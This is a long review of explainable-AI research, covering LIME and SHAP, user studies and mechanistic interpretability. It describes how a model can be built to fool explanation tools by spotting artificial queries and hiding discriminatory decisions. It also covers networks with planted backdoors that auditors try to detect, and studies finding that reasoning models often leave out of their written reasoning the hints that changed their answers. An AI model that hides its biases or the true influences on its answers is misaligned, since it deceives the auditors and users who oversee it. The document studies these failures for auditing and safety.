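A company can exploit the fact that LIME and SHAP query the model about people who do not exist. If LIME adds random noise to a credit file, the result might be an applicant with 1.3 missed payments. Slack and colleagues found that a classifier can learn to tell these artificial records from real ones. They then built models that discriminated when the input looked like a real person, but based their decisions on a harmless feature when it looked artificial. The explanations therefore mostly described the harmless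 behavior.

"Fooling LIME and SHAP" (2020) reports tests of models built to hide their bias from both methods. The tests used records of criminal defendants in Florida, crime figures for American communities and German loan applications. The models decided entirely by race in the first two cases and by gender in the third. LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every test case in the first two datasets and for most of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool, but in most cases it also failed to rank race or gender first.

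The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions about real people as the original discriminatory models, but those built to fool SHAP decided differently in a noticeable minority of cases. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an examiner who used both would have caught them. Changing LIME's width σ made no difference.

These results show that a harmless-looking explanation is poor evidence that a model is harmless, at least when its owner has a reason to hide something. They don't show that any lender has hidden a model's behaviour this way. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* has also prompted work on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). An examiner might do better to look at the decisions themselves. If a model decides entirely by race, a simple count of real decisions would show that it approves one group and refuses the other.

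### What one can infer from an attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues show that an attribution can mislead even when it is calculated honestly and exactly. Their example is a clinical trial study that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the result, an inference they prove is unsafe.

The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the person and its average prediction for the comparison group. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it calculates each feature's contribution from that feature's function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

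Suppose the applicant sees such an attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near her own data, for instance that a slightly higher income would raise her score or that it would lower it. Specificity is the probability that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she accepts the second when that one is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

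specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

She could reach 1 by tossing a coin, which would give her one half for each.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around her value and the comparison group includes people outside the range she is asking about. The second is that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near her with a shape made of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

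An example with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. Both give the applicant 15 points, and both have an average score of 20, so any complete method must attribute −5 to her income at either lender. The first lender's score rises steadily with income, but the second's dips just above €30,000 before rising again, so a small raise would lower her score there. The attribution is the same because it depends on the average over everyone, and the second lender's scores for people with very different incomes can offset the dip in that average.

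This result concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and other methods on trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They then checked whether the attributions showed in which direction a feature should change, and whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because the questions were about small changes, but every method was close to chance on the images.

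Even for a class of very simple models with one input, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time under the paper's assumptions.

SHAP was designed to divide up a prediction, not to predict the effect of a change. But an applicant who reads "income: −12" in a refusal letter will almost certainly conclude that earning more would help. She would be right about the invented lender, because its formula is linear, but if the lender used a neural network, she could not tell whether earning more would help.

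### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether the recipient of an explanation learns anything from it about the model that she did not know from the decision. From all the models she considers possible, they keep those that would have given her the same score. Then they keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the second set is less flexible than the first.

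They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions F can match random labels:

Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are randomly drawn people, and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss. If the set contains a matching function for almost any labels, knowing that the model belongs to the set lets us infer very little about how it treats other people.

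By this measure, a gradient is informative if the recipient knows the model is linear, because the gradient and one score then determine the whole formula. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, because the function could change direction arbitrarily close to her data point.

The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP takes account of people far from the applicant. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of other people without changing that average or those scores. If the recipient knows the tree has a limited depth, SHAP is informative, given a large enough sample.

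The usual kind of counterfactual explanation also fails for complex models, because it describes only one other input. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the smallest change that alters the decision is informative even for complex models, but practical search methods do not provide that guarantee. Another remedy is to guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly for inputs near the person's. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes gradient explanations informative if the model's gradients are also bounded.

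They conclude that, without such assurances, it is hard to imagine how current methods could be appropriate for auditing or regulation. The argument is convincing for auditing, but their definition seems too strict for an individual. Under that definition, "You would have got the loan with an income of €56,000" is uninformative if the model is complex, yet it tells an applicant who is about to earn exactly that, with everything else unchanged, what she needs to know.

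### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations. A developer debugging her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get, and if two methods disagree, she can look at both. A bank that has refused someone a loan may have to defend the decision against the applicant. The bank chooses the explanation, and it has no incentive to give the applicant grounds for a complaint.

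They list four things that the bank can vary: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and, for methods such as SHAP, the comparison data. The bank doesn't need to falsify anything or build a disguised model like Slack and colleagues'. In the table at the start of this section, the invented lender has three different main reasons, all calculated correctly, and can send whichever is hardest to contest. Counterfactuals allow a similar choice, with more than 100 available for each person in a German credit dataset.

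In ordinary life, people who repeatedly explain their decisions to each other have some protection against false explanations, because anyone who gives one risks losing the other's trust. But a loan applicant may ask for an explanation only once, and she can't easily test it.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether applicants could check their explanations by pooling them. The paper's auditor sees many people's decisions and explanations but has no other access to the model. Each explanation is meant to describe the model in a small region around one person, so the auditor needs other people in that region to check it. When there are many features, the region usually contains nobody else. For example, a region that covers half the population on each of 30 independent features contains about one person in a billion.

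Larger regions would make such an audit possible, but simple explanations are less likely to be accurate over them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that even an explanation that passed the audit could mislead people in some other way. An auditor who can query the model freely is in a much better position, but Bordt and colleagues think such an auditor should usually test the decisions directly, which makes the explanations redundant.

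### Fixed standards, narrower questions and simpler models

The simplest response to the problem of the comparison group is for a regulator to choose the group instead of the lender. For example, it could require every lender to compare refused applicants with those who only just reached the threshold. The rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but applicants could compare letters from different lenders. However, it would deal with only one of the four things on Bordt and colleagues' list. The regulator would also have to prescribe the method and its settings, and the lender would still control the model. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem would also still apply, because it holds for any comparison group that meets its assumptions.

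Narrower questions are more promising. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about that. If the applicant asks whether she would have got the loan without the missed payment, one can find out by running the model once with the missed payment removed from her record.

Questions about a range of values take more queries. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and the output can't change faster than a known rate L. After n random queries, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

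1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The number grows very quickly if several features can change together. For ten, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries, which is a lot for a person but not for a computer.

The American rule that lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal is also fairly narrow, which Chung and colleagues think makes it workable. But a lender with dozens of features must still decide which reasons are the principal ones, and that again depends on the comparison group. Asking about the effect of one specified change avoids having to choose a comparison group, but the applicant has to know which change to ask about, and she must either trust the lender's answer or have somebody check it.

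Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. The later theorems strengthen her case. If SHAP is reliable only when the model is known to be simple, a lender with such a model could often show the applicant the calculation itself. But even an interpretable model leaves some choice in how to explain a decision. The lender in the opening table uses a formula that anyone can work out by hand, and it can still pick among three main reasons. Seeing the formula and the threshold is what protects the applicant, and a lender may refuse to show her those because they are trade secrets.

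The other objection is that interpretable models may be less accurate, which Rudin disputes for data of the kind found in a credit file. Bordt and colleagues worry that excluding black boxes from every high-risk use could hold back innovation in fields such as healthcare, but they see no alternative to interpretable or similarly constrained models if society is unwilling to leave the owner of a black box any discretion. In their diabetes example, the linear model and the random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the remaining 6%. A lender could make the same comparison on its own past applications, and a regulator could ask to see the result before accepting that the lender needs a model it cannot show to anyone.

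## Whether explanations help the people who receive them, 2019 to 2026

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still not help the person who reads it. To test this, researchers give people a task, show explanations to some of them, and compare the results. Whether an explanation helps depends largely on the task. People may want to predict a model's next output, make a good decision with its advice, find its faults, or contest a decision made about them.

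### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new case. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods this way on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or not, and another predicted from a person's records whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

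In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and then predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the network's answers to the new cases again. In the other test, they saw a case with the network's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version of the case, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers chose cases so that the networks were wrong half the time. A student who only worked out the correct answer would therefore have done no better than chance.

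LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income records by 11.25 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. On the film reviews it added 0.99 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A method that explains a case by comparing it to a similar known case added 9.53 points when students predicted how altering a case would change the result, but it didn't help them with new cases. No other result was statistically significant, including those for a combination of four methods.

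Hase and Bansal urge caution because their margins of error are wide, almost 9 points either way for LIME on the income records. They also report 20 comparisons, and chance alone would make about one in 20 look significant at the usual threshold. So there is some evidence, though weak, that LIME helps people predict the output of a model that uses a table of features, like a lender's.

The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network had given its answer. These ratings did not indicate how well the students then predicted the network's answers. On the income records, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 points. The combined explanations were among the best rated in both tasks, although they had no clear effect on accuracy.

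### A formula in plain view

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the most faithful explanation there is, the model's own formula. In four experiments, 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York flats using a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others only its estimate, and the model used either two or eight features. All of these groups saw the same flats and, with one exception, the same estimates, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

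In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its estimates. But when they gave their own estimates, they followed the formula no more closely than people shown an eight-feature black box followed that model. Following the formula more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary flats. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000.

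The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had, so its estimate for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, had the same result.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before learning there was a model, and showing them the model's weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, the harm returned, but it essentially disappeared among people who saw a message pointing out that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

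Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who were busy reading the weights overlooked how odd the flat was. The first two experiments support this, since the group that saw all eight weights was the worst at predicting both the model's output and the prices.

These experiments challenge Rudin's case for interpretable models but don't refute it. They tested one pricing formula on people with no stake in the result, and an auditor would have more time and more reason to look closely. But they suggest that if the invented lender showed a loan officer its formula, she might be less likely to notice an applicant recorded as having spent 99 years in the same job. A note that the figure is unusual would probably help her more than the formula's weights.

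### Advice that is right and advice that is wrong

Several studies had found that people given an AI's recommendation make more accurate decisions if they also see an explanation of it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared eight such studies and found that in every one the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it helped. (This is not the Bansal who worked with Hase.) In one of the eight, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

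If the AI is much better than the person, anything that makes her agree with it more often will improve her results, even if she understands nothing. Some simple arithmetic shows this. When there are only two possible answers,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is how often she accepts a right one and b is how often she accepts a wrong one. Suppose an explanation makes her accept 5 percentage points more of both kinds. If the AI is right 84% of the time, her accuracy rises by 0.84 × 5 − 0.16 × 5 = 3.4 points. If it is right only 30% of the time, she loses 2 points. In neither case has she become any better at telling good advice from bad, which would require the gap between a and b to grow.

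Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk either to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Each group had about 100 participants. Everyone who got the AI's recommendation saw the AI's confidence level, and some groups also saw an explanation.

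On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, they were right 89% of the time, better than people or the AI alone. When LIME also highlighted the words that favoured the recommended answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in this task or the other two.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects partly cancel out in the averages. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved results by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes there, so participants may have learned to rely on it less. DARPA had reported that explanations helped more when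 the AI was wrong. The book reviews show that this can happen, but the results on the other two tasks were the opposite.

The researchers also tried to reduce this over-reliance by showing the evidence for the AI's top two answers, instead of just one, when its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the low-confidence recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

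### Doctors with a good model and a biased one

Crowd workers might be careless, so it matters whether professionals do better. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. The trial involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Of these, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without, according to The Hospitalist.

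The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in each. One of the researchers told Clinical Lab Products that their accuracy without help was about 73%. Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. The explanations were based on the X-ray images.

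Healthcare Dive reports that the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result for specialists. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad saliency map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant. Practice may account for part of the gain, because the surgeons worked through the conditions in that order.

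The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people working alone.

| Task | AI's advice | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | +7 | +6 |
| Brain scans | +5.2 | +6.0 |
| Respiratory failure, standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | −11.3 | −9.0 |

Most of both the benefit and the harm came from the advice. Adding an explanation never changed the result by more than 2.3 points.

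Positive results are hard to interpret without knowing how often the advice was right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit in remote consultations, but the clinicians received only correct advice. In the formula above, p was therefore 1 and accuracy was the share of advice they accepted, so anything that made them more likely to accept advice would have improved it. The paper acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

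Other remedies may work better than explanations against a biased model. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* tested ways of telling people about an AI's errors in three experiments where participants classified invented tissue samples. As the title indicates, the warnings reduced the bias people picked up from the AI. A warning is also much easier to produce than an explanation, although it does not identify which recommendation is wrong.

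### Hundreds of experiments together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

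Whether the AI explained its answer or showed its confidence made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on these features. The results depended instead on who was better at the task. If people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

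Their conclusion about explanations is somewhat too strong. They did not find a significant difference, but that does not show that there is none, especially when the experiments vary this much. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways. For instance, the researchers suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is better evidence because it adds an explanation and keeps everything else the same, and it supports the same conclusion.

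Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since found a more favourable result for generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and this time the improvement was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

This does not yet show that explanations have started to work. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They did not correct for the number of factors they examined, and they warn that a factor's apparent effect may come from something else that the experiments with that factor have in common. An explanation from a generative system is also usually more text from the same system, which is quite different from a LIME or SHAP list.

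Explanations could also produce this result merely by making people agree with a good AI more often. The result concerns improvement over people working alone, and AI help improved people's results most where the AI alone was better than they were. Ruling out simple agreement would require knowing how people did when the AI was wrong, or at least how well the AI did without them. Fewer than a tenth of the 1,955 results include a figure for the AI alone.

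### True but useless, persuasive but unconnected

A faithful explanation describes the model, but the person making the decision also needs to know about the case itself. Suppose the loan officer has to judge whether the refused applicant would repay. A correct list of contributions shows her that income, years in the job and the missed payment all lowered the score. To judge whether the model is wrong about this applicant and should be overruled, she needs information it lacks, such as the news that the applicant has just signed a permanent contract.

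An explanation can also be true but not apply to the case someone needs to predict. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, a network rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A method called Anchor, which looks for words that are enough to secure a prediction, named the word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict how the network would rate the sentence with three words changed, including "bittersweet". Anchor's rule applies only to sentences containing that word, so even a correct rule could not tell them the new rating. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students answered correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as they would have by guessing.

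The logic questions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* are an example of the opposite case, an explanation that persuades people without reflecting the model. No software could produce sensible reasons for the AI's answers, so the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote a logical argument for each wrong one. When the AI picked a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it that had nothing to do with how the AI had chosen. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, these explanations were not faithful at all. Yet they evidently persuaded people, since participants who read them did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than participants who saw only its confidence.

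People also liked such explanations. For the beer reviews, one of the researchers picked out a convincing phrase for each side. Of the participants who saw these phrases, 70% found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure, but the first group's decisions were not significantly better. This can happen because a mixed review usually contains support for both verdicts, so there is nearly always plausible evidence for a wrong answer. The same is true of credit files, since most applicants have something in their favour and something against them.

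### Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

Explanations have a better reputation as a tool for developers. They helped show that one classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them, and why another network mistook doctors for nurses. But *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) found that even data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools meant to help them examine their models.

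The wolf classifier relied on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but has no connection to the answer. In practice, the pattern may be far less obvious than snow, and a developer does not know in advance whether there is one.

Adebayo and colleagues, who had devised the randomisation tests for saliency maps, later tested whether explanations help people find faults in models. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reported that people asked to identify defective models relied mainly on the models' predictions and not on the feature attributions. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), they trained models to rely on false cues planted in the images. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was something like a blurred background.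 A heat map can highlight the background, but a viewer is unlikely to conclude from it that the network is reacting to the blur.

They also found the reverse problem, in which attributions wrongly suggested that a model relied on a false cue. A developer who acted on one of these would try to fix a fault that didn't exist.

Both problems should be smaller for a lender, because its features have names. If the lender's model had learned to penalise applications from one branch, "branch" would appear in the list of contributions, and a developer might see at once that it does not belong there. This works only if the pattern has its own column. A fault in the values of a legitimate feature, such as the 99 years, would look like ordinary credit for long employment.

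### The person whom the decision concerns

The participants in these experiments were students predicting strangers' incomes, crowd workers pricing flats and clinicians reading case descriptions. None of them was contesting a decision about themselves, so the results apply only partly to someone who has been refused a loan.

A loan applicant's task is in some ways easier than the loan officer's, because she doesn't have to judge whether the model is right in general. A plain list of the data used may be enough for her to spot someone else's missed payment in her file.

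The applicant's situation is harder in other ways. Bansal and colleagues' participants judged 50 reviews and learned after each one whether they had been right, which may be how those in the book task came to distrust the AI. The applicant gets one letter and no feedback. In the third pricing experiment, it helped people to form their own view before they saw the model's prediction. The applicant often cannot do this, because she first learns of the refusal from the letter that explains it.

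A study covered in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* comes somewhat closer to her position because its 118 participants were not experts. The researchers randomly assigned them to counterfactual explanations, LIME or LRP, a method that traces a network's output back through its layers. Counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed for people without technical training, did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the researchers measured these outcomes with questionnaires, and Hase and Bansal's students gave good ratings to explanations that did not help them.

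A direct test would not be hard to design. A researcher could give people invented credit files, some with a planted error, and tell them that a lender had refused them. One group would get only the refusal, a second would also get a SHAP list, and a third would get a few counterfactuals instead. The researcher would count how many in each group found the error and how many filed a complaint that could not succeed. The stranger's missed payment would be a good test case, since a good explanation would have to show the applicant both the error and that correcting it would not get her the loan.

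### Babic and Cohen's bait and switch

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object to post-hoc explanations on principle. People who ask to understand a black box are promised that explainable AI will let them, but they receive a second, simpler account, fitted afterwards to the black box's output. People who follow this account may feel that they understand the model when they understand only the substitute.

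The experiments support part of this. People gave high ratings to explanations that did not help them, and arguments the AI had never used persuaded them to accept its mistakes. But a substitute can still be useful. LIME seems to have helped students predict the output of a model that used tabular data, even though it only approximated that model. A counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan with an income of €56,000" does not claim to explain how the model works, so it is hard to accuse a lender that promised only a counterfactual of substituting something else.

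It is also doubtful that a real understanding of the model would have helped people make better decisions. The people who saw the flat-pricing formula had the understanding that Babic and Cohen say a post-hoc explanation does not provide. Their estimates were no better than those of people with a black box for ordinary flats, and worse for unusual ones.

The formula did help the researchers who ran the experiment. They used its large weight on bathrooms to work out which flats the model would get wrong, and built their test around a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues remark that this analysis would have been harder with a black box. A neural network, for example, has no short list of weights to read.

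## Why AI safety researchers turned to the inside of the model, 2018 to 2026

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. They want to predict a large neural network's mistakes by looking inside it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their flat-pricing formula.

Chris Olah, one of these safety researchers, led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. That year, another researcher described Olah's thinking in the post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warned that it was an interpretation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) Olah's main hope was that developers could check what a system had learned before they released it. If it had learned something dangerous instead of what they intended, they could discard it and train another. According to the post, this works only as long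 as the system isn't actively trying to deceive the people inspecting it.

Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to work out what the first one did, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes.

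Olah thought that people could in principle translate a whole network into readable code. The code might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. He contrasted this with most other interpretability work, which tried to approximate what a network does in particular cases.

### Faults that one explanation cannot show

Suppose a programmer gives the invented lender's model a hidden rule that approves anyone whose recorded income is exactly €31,337. If neither the refused applicant nor anyone in her comparison group earns that amount, her SHAP list is the same as it would be without the rule. The list is also correct, because the rule played no part in her refusal. To find the rule with SHAP, an auditor would have to explain the decision about somebody who earns €31,337. But an auditor who thought of trying that income would see the surprising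 approval without needing an explanation.

A single explanation can reveal a fault that affects most ordinary cases. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, mention a hospital that accepted only candidates with programming experience for jobs entering patient data. A faithful explanation of almost any rejection would have revealed that requirement.

Safety researchers worry more about faults that ordinary cases do not trigger. Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), in the fifth of their *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts, describe models that behave normally until some secret condition occurs and then reliably misbehave. They want tools that let people predict how a model will behave in various situations without testing it.

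Hendrycks and Woodside had a low opinion of the existing methods by that standard. In a parenthesis, and without argument, they call "nearly all work on saliency maps" an area known to be bad. The randomisation tests and their successors justify this for some methods, but it is too harsh on Grad-CAM, which helped its developers find out why a network mistook female doctors for nurses. Hendrycks and Woodside also complain that transparency research had missed its own goals, such as finding a function that somebody else had planted in a network, which is essentially Olah's auditing game. They list several criticisms, though they do not share all of them, including that DARPA had spent tens of millions of dollars on the area without producing anything solid.

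### Networks with planted faults

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested an easier version of the game. They trained 12 normal image networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and assembled 24 abnormal ones. They applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and Caricatures to all of them. Caricatures generates a new picture that activates a chosen layer much as the original photograph does.

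For each photograph, they calculated an anomaly score:

A = average distance from the abnormal network's picture to the 12 normal networks' pictures / average distance between the normal networks' pictures

The distance estimates how different two pictures look to a person. A score of about 1 means the abnormal network's picture does not stand out. A method *detects* an abnormal network if the network's average score over 50 photographs is higher than every normal network's.

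Ten of the abnormal networks had conspicuous faults, most of which noticeably lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Every method detected at least nine of these. The other 14 had subtler faults of four kinds:

- **Backdoor:** the network gets almost every photograph wrong if it contains a certain planted pattern.
- **False cue:** some or all of the training photographs had the number of the correct class printed in the corner.
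- **Missing class:** the training data contained no pictures of one of the 1,000 classes, such as backpacks.
- **Blurred faces:** the training photographs had blurred faces, which mainly affects a few classes, such as harmonicas.

The table gives the number of networks that each method detected.

| Method | Backdoor (of 6) | False cue (of 4) | Missing class (of 3) | Blurred faces (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
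| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No method detected more than half of the 14.

Some of these failures came more from the choice of photographs than from the methods. The researchers picked the 50 photographs at random, so there was only about a 5% chance that any of them showed a backpack. The network may process photographs without a backpack normally, and faithful explanations of them would then look normal too, as with the hidden income rule.

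A second test addressed this limitation by including photographs that triggered the fault. For each network, the researchers mixed 40 ordinary photographs with 40 on which the network behaved abnormally. They calculated the probability that a random photograph from the second group had a higher anomaly score than a random one from the first. Guessing would give 50%. For the backdoors, the four attribution methods scored between 94% and 100%. For the missing classes, only 2 of 33 results were above 70%, counting each of the seven layers tested with Caricatures separately.

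Denain and Steinhardt made both tests easy on purpose, so a failure is more informative than a success. A real auditor would not have 12 healthy copies of the network for comparison, or a set of photographs on which the network is known to go wrong. The methods' success with backdoors is less useful than it looks, because the auditor would first need a photograph containing the planted pattern. Denain and Steinhardt also cite a 2023 study by Casper and colleagues in which most attribution methods could roughly locate such patterns but did no better than a simple baseline.

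### Following one answer through the network

Olah's approach became known as mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as a bottom-up approach that studies a model's basic components, such as its neurons, layers and connections.

Dario Amodei, who founded the AI company Anthropic with Olah and others, describes some results of this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). In image networks, researchers found a car detector that works by detecting wheels below the car's body. Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons respond to many unrelated words and concepts. Researchers used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons that respond to a single concept. They call these combinations features, although in a credit file the word means an entry such as income. Anthropic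 found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs, which trace the intermediate steps a model takes to turn one specific prompt into a response (Willison, 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, quoting one of the papers). To make a graph, the researchers replace parts of the network with more readable components trained to imitate them. They run the prompt, record which features become active, and calculate how much each feature strengthens or weakens the others. Then they drop the weak links and draw the rest as a graph leading from the words of the prompt to the answer.

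Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin".

For example, suppose "Texas" has a strength of 4 and "capital" a strength of 3, and each has a link to "Austin" with a weight of 0.5. Their contributions are 2 and 1.5, which gives "Austin" a total of 3.5. If the graph is right, switching off "Texas" should reduce this to 1.5. The researchers can then switch off "Texas" in the real network, and if the model is still just as likely to answer "Austin", the graph is wrong.

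When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a saliency map could highlight "Dallas" and "capital" but not "Texas", because that word is not in the question. One model might work out that Dallas is in Texas before answering, while another might have memorised the answer. If the two models always gave the same outputs, integrated gradients could not distinguish them, but an attribution graph could.

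But a graph explains only one response. It may reveal something about others, because features recur. Willison notes that the model used similar circuits, or connected groups of features, for the same prompt in three languages. Still, nobody can tell from the Dallas graph what the model would do with an unrelated prompt. The researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they highlighted were successes. Amodei says they found their circuits by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

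### When the model writes its own explanation

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer, even though anyone can read it and it looks like the explanation a refused applicant would want.

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the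 time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 39.7% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

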